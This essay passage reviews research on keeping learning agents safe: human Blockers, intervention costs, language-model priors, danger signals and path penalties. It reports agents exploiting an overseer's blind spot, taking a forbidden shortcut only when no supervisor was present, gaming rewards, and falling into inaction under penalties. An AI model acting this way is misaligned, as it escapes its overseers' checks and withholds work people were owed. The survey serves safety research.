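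Permanent protection can fail too. In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, a danger the Blocker did not recognise. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent twenty minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples, and retraining it then cut the average death rate to a twentieth of what it had been. A learner that keeps trying things will tend to find a safeguard's mistakes if exploiting them is rewarded, as this agent did without any intention of deceiving the Blocker.

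### The cost of watching for rare dangers

Human oversight takes more work when dangers are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time it takes as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. This $\rho$ was low because a new agent often tries forbidden actions. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent, a person would have to watch for about 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples.

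An agent that is already fairly safe takes more human time to make completely safe by blocking its catastrophic actions. In a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous places. They suggest letting agents seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, or calling the person only when an agent approaches something unfamiliar, much as Plaut and colleagues' agents ask for help.

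Later researchers have tried to help learners gain more from each intervention. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system in which a classifier learns from people to detect unsafe states, then hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes RLIF, which treats the start of each intervention as a penalty. The robot can then learn from a person who steps in at the right moment but doesn't know how best to correct the mistake.

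According to *UniIntervene++*, most such methods still rely on a person to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and choose the correction. *UniIntervene++* instead gives these tasks to a second program that learns alongside the robot, and keeps human takeover as a backstop. This could save a lot of labour, but the second program may miss dangers it has not yet encountered, so the person is likely to matter most early in training.

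Delayed harm is harder for human overseers to prevent. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that an overseer could block at the last moment, such as a paddle entering the forbidden zone. They point out that a player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, and that preventing this kind of harm requires a much better understanding of the game. An overseer who understands the cause can block it however late the harm would come, but one who doesn't know that pink berries are poisonous would watch an agent eat one, see no harm for a hundred steps, and label the act as safe.

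## Does pretraining do the work of an innate bias?

An overseer could learn that pink berries are poisonous by reading about them, and a language model can acquire knowledge in the same way. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and later let it act and learn from rewards. The text covers deadly mushrooms, asbestos and commands that erase a disk, so before reinforcement learning begins, the model has already been trained on descriptions of far more harms than any animal could survive experiencing.

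Rats are born ready to blame tastes for illness, whereas a language model learns its bias from data. But the model learns from people's experience before it takes any action of its own, which is why Karpathy compared pretraining with evolution. Reading is especially useful for learning about delayed penalties. A model that reads a sentence linking asbestos to disease decades later doesn't have to solve that credit assignment problem, because medical researchers have already solved it.

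Pretraining also differs from evolution because it favours accurate prediction of text, including text in which somebody does something reckless, whereas evolution favoured animals that avoided poison. A description of a danger helps only if the model recognises the danger when it meets it. An animal born with a dislike of bitterness can reject a bitter plant by taste, without having to identify it.

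If pretraining substitutes for an innate bias, a pretrained agent should commit fewer harmful acts before it learns to avoid a danger than the same agent without pretraining. This comparison works poorly for a language model, because an untrained one would produce random characters and be too incompetent to do harm. The chance that six random keystrokes spell "rm -rf", the start of a command that deletes files without asking, is about one in 700 billion. Pretraining gives a model both the ability to delete a database and knowledge of why it shouldn't, so researchers have mostly tested narrower questions.

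### Borrowed judgement

One way around the problem is to start with an untrained learner and give it extra rewards based on a language model's judgments. Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) did this in *LMPriors* with a deep Q-network, the kind of program that kept repeating disasters in Lipton and colleagues' experiments. It had to cross an island to a goal without entering the water, but the simulated world gave no penalty for getting wet. The researchers prompted GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to rate a robot's distance from the water as good, bad or neutral. They converted its answers into extra rewards of −1 in the water, −0.3 close to it, and 0.6 and 0.95 further away.

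Over 100,000 training steps, the program with GPT-3's judgements entered the water 2,917 times on average, compared with 8,278 for the program without them. Both eventually found the best route.

The comparison favours GPT-3 in two ways. Its prompt included the fact that the robot was not waterproof and examples of good and bad decisions. The other program had no penalty for water at all, so any penalty for water might have produced part of the improvement. A third program, with a plain penalty set by a programmer, would show how much GPT-3's knowledge added. The advised program still entered the water thousands of times because it received the advice only as reward and had to act before it could learn from it.

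A language model can also connect a written rule with the things it applies to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes agents told to avoid one kind of hazard, such as lava, while looking for objects in a simulated world. Pretrained models turned the instruction into penalties, though a person still had to say what was dangerous. In some tasks, these agents learned safer behaviour than agents trained with the true penalties.

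### One bit of warning

A language model acting as the agent can use what it has read to interpret a warning. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) placed two commercial models in five small grid worlds with hidden dangers. In one, pushing a box into a corner was an irreversible mistake. In another, an item worth 5 points made most of the agent's later movements random.

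The model planned a few episodes, then saw its rewards and an unexplained list of the dangerous steps. From these it wrote a short set of rules in English to follow in the next round. Its network never changed, so the rules held everything it learned. In one run through all five worlds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 11 warnings in the first round and none afterwards. For the box, it worked out that entering the square from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe.

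Gallego also told the model only that an episode had included something dangerous, without saying at which step. It still found the safe behaviour in the three worlds for which he reports results, sometimes a round later. This is a small credit assignment problem, since the plans were at most about twenty steps long and the warning came at the end of the episode, and he did not test longer delays.

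The agent was sometimes unsafe even when no warning sounded. In one world, a short cut crossed a forbidden tile. If a supervisor was present, the agent lost reward for crossing, and if not, only a hidden safety score fell. The warning sounded only when the agent crossed without a supervisor present. The safe route earns a hidden score of 41 and the short cut 17. Claude's hidden scores in the final round were 17, 25 and 41 in the three repetitions, so in two of them it was still taking the short cut at least some of the time.

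Without warnings, the same models usually kept to the unsafe route, so pretraining alone was not enough. But Gallego had deliberately removed any hint of danger from the descriptions. The item that made movements random was described only as worth 5 points, so the models could not have used their pretraining to recognize the danger. GPT-3, by contrast, had the information that its robot wasn't waterproof.

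Models that rewrote their rules from rewards alone sometimes became less safe. In a race round a small track, Claude initially went the right way, but after two rounds of reflection it usually went the wrong way. Gallego interprets this as the agent learning to exploit the reward, but that can't be the whole explanation, because its typical visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5. Every episode report it reflected on also stated that there had been no safety warnings, which is false reassurance rather than a lack of information.

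Gallego says standard reinforcement learning would need thousands of updates to learn what these models learned in 5 to 15 episodes. That is plausible, but he did not run a standard learner for comparison.

### Penalizing the path

Gallego's models learned by taking notes, whereas Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, retrained the network with penalties. These penalties targeted harms that don't affect whether the agent succeeds. For example, an agent that phones companies for a customer may settle a bill by calling outside business hours or skipping a required check, and a reward for settling the bill wouldn't discourage either.

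A common way to train language models is to let the model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the group's average is $\bar r$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the method makes the attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

When all attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are all zero. The model then learns nothing, even if it did damage along the way.

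Li and Shi keep the reward for the outcome and add a path score, for which a program checks each action against fixed rules. The program penalizes violations, such as destructive commands, and gives credit for compliant acts, such as making required checks. Suppose four attempts all fail, but two of them delete a database and get a path score of −1, while the others get 0. The average score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 for the destructive attempts and +1 for the others. The model can therefore learn not to delete databases even if it hasn't yet solved any tasks.

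They tested this on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which a model types real commands into an isolated computer. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained language model. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| | Outcome reward with path penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

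The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. The model committed about one violation per twenty productive actions with the penalties and almost one per productive action without them, so it didn't become safer by doing less. However, it was too weak to solve most of the tasks, and a more capable model might gain more from a harmful shortcut. Li and Shi's results on simpler tasks in system administration and customer service partly address this concern, because the models had a high success rate there and the penalties raised the share of episodes without violations from almost none to nearly all.

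The penalties worked only when combined with other training measures. In a test on mathematical proofs, a model that was penalized for faulty steps but never rewarded stopped solving problems in all three runs, because the surest way to avoid a faulty step is to attempt none. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. In the administration and service tasks, adding penalties to the outcome reward still gave unreliable results. The model became consistently successful and compliant only when the researchers also gave credit for compliant acts, showed it a few scripted examples at the start, and phased out the path signal once it complied.

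These experiments provide little evidence about how much harm pretraining prevents, because every model in them was pretrained. They do show that pretraining didn't prevent violations when models were rewarded only for the outcome. Each penalty also came immediately and applied to the act that broke the rule, so the models never had to trace delayed harm to its cause.

### The safe act has to be within reach

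Reward can reinforce a compliant act only if the model sometimes tries it. Li and Shi demonstrated this with a protected file that the agent could change only after reading a separate access file and requesting permission. If the agent skipped either step, the computer reported success but left the file unchanged. The pretrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt contained the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes, while adding a single demonstration led to perfect performance on new cases.

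If a model tries the right act once in 1,000 attempts, and training samples its attempts in groups of eight, roughly one group in 125 will include the act and allow it to be reinforced. More training doesn't help if the model never tries the act. Pretraining therefore influences how quickly a model learns precautions and which ones it can learn at all, much as a dog's nature seems to keep it from learning to yawn for food.

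Learning from penalties depends on pretraining in another way. A penalty makes one act less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other acts. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out where it goes. A model chooses each word according to scores, and if it is penalized for choosing $y$, which had probability $\pi_y$, the scores change in proportion to

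$$-\pi_y(1-\pi_y)\ \text{ for } y, \qquad +\pi_v\,\pi_y\ \text{ for any other option } v$$

When one option is penalized, the alternatives that were already likely gain the most probability. Suppose an agent with a full disk deletes old files with probability 0.6, asks its user with probability 0.3 and compresses the files with probability 0.1. After one penalty for deleting, with a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. An option that started at one in a million stays at about one in a million. The penalty thus makes the agent less likely to delete files, but what it does instead depends largely on pretraining.

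Zhu and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems by penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones. This often worked as well as training on both right and wrong answers. One model, Qwen3-4B, has a mode for reasoning at length, which the researchers switched off. After the training, it solved 94.0% of test problems at the first attempt, close to the 94.5% it manages with the mode on. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability that the model already had.

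Penalties alone worked here but led to inaction in Li and Shi's proofs, probably because Zhu and colleagues penalized every response that wasn't correct, so a model could not avoid the penalty by declining to answer. Most real harms are different because an agent can usually avoid them by doing nothing.

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at every problem. It concluded that the original models were already capable of the trained models' reasoning, and that training mostly made them use it more often. It also found some problems that only the original models could solve.

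Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, overcame this limit with outside help. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it worked solutions to twenty of them, then continued reinforcement learning. The share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also cite studies in which longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve without worked solutions.

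This work on the limits of pretraining is about solving reasoning problems, and avoiding harm may often be easier than that. The safe act is frequently simple, such as stopping, asking or leaving a file alone, and a pretrained model will try such things now and then. The limits should matter most when safety requires an unusual procedure, like adding ash to the pot when cooking maize.

### Clues from several timescales

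Pretrained agents still have to trace late outcomes to their causes when nothing they have read identifies the cause. RUDDER trains a network to redistribute the final reward. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use the text that an agent sees after each action instead. A reply such as "Nothing happens" counts as −1, and a reply that reports a visible effect, such as opening a drawer, counts as +1. A second signal looks at the last several replies and is negative if all of them were bad or none was good. The method then multiplies each step's share of the long-term outcome by

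$$w = 1+\lambda\,(\alpha\, c_{\text{immediate}} + \beta\, c_{\text{recent}})$$

where $c_{\text{immediate}}$ and $c_{\text{recent}}$ are the two signals, the other letters set their influence, and fixed limits keep $w$ from becoming extreme.

On simulated household tasks, a small language model trained this way succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% without the extra signals. Using only the immediate signal gave 91.0% and using only the recent one gave 91.4%, so neither helped by itself. Huo and colleagues list the same scores for the older method at both model sizes, which is probably a copying error, so the gain is less certain for the larger model.

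The experiments measured success at errands and online shopping, not harm. If an agent ate a poisonous berry, the reply would show that it had eaten a berry, and the method would count this as progress. With $\lambda=0.4$ and $\alpha=1.5$, and ignoring the recent signal, a later penalty of 10 would count as 16 against each act with a visible effect and 4 against each act without one. This bias is sensible because an act that changed nothing is unlikely to have caused the harm, but it would penalize eating the harmless berries as much as eating the poisonous one.

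### Knowing and avoiding

A language model can predict that a command will destroy data, much as Robinson and Berridge's rats could predict salt from a lever. The prediction affects what the model does only if the model is also disposed to seek or avoid that outcome. In animals, innate likes and dislikes provide this disposition, but a language model's developers have to supply an equivalent through further training or instructions.

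Li and Shi asked a model to judge its own actions and used its judgments as penalties. In a customer service task, the model caught every violation that the fixed rules caught, and 94% of the actions it flagged were real violations. But after training on these judgments, it committed 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Training on the fixed rules reduced violations to 0.38 per episode, although the variation between runs suggests that only one run in three learned to complete the task. Li and Shi attribute the worse result from self-judgment to the actions the model wrongly flagged. Relying on a model's own warnings of danger is therefore riskier than their accuracy suggests.

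In other tests, the model missed nearly all violations that depended on an earlier step, such as overwriting a file without having read it, even when it was given the rules. A critic with this weakness would be poorly suited to tracing delayed harm to its cause.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence that pretrained agents don't necessarily avoid harm. Its agents used software tools whose results were simulated by a second language model, and were scored separately on safety and helpfulness. All of the original models scored poorly on safety. The researchers had expected them to behave safely and had planned to test whether training for helpfulness would make them less safe, so they first had to train them to be safe. When they then trained the models to be helpful, 84% of the improvement in safety remained. The networks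 in Lipton's and Saunders's experiments, which were not pretrained, went back to causing catastrophes as they continued to learn. But those networks were trained for much longer and on different tasks, so the contrast can't show that pretraining made the safer behaviour last.
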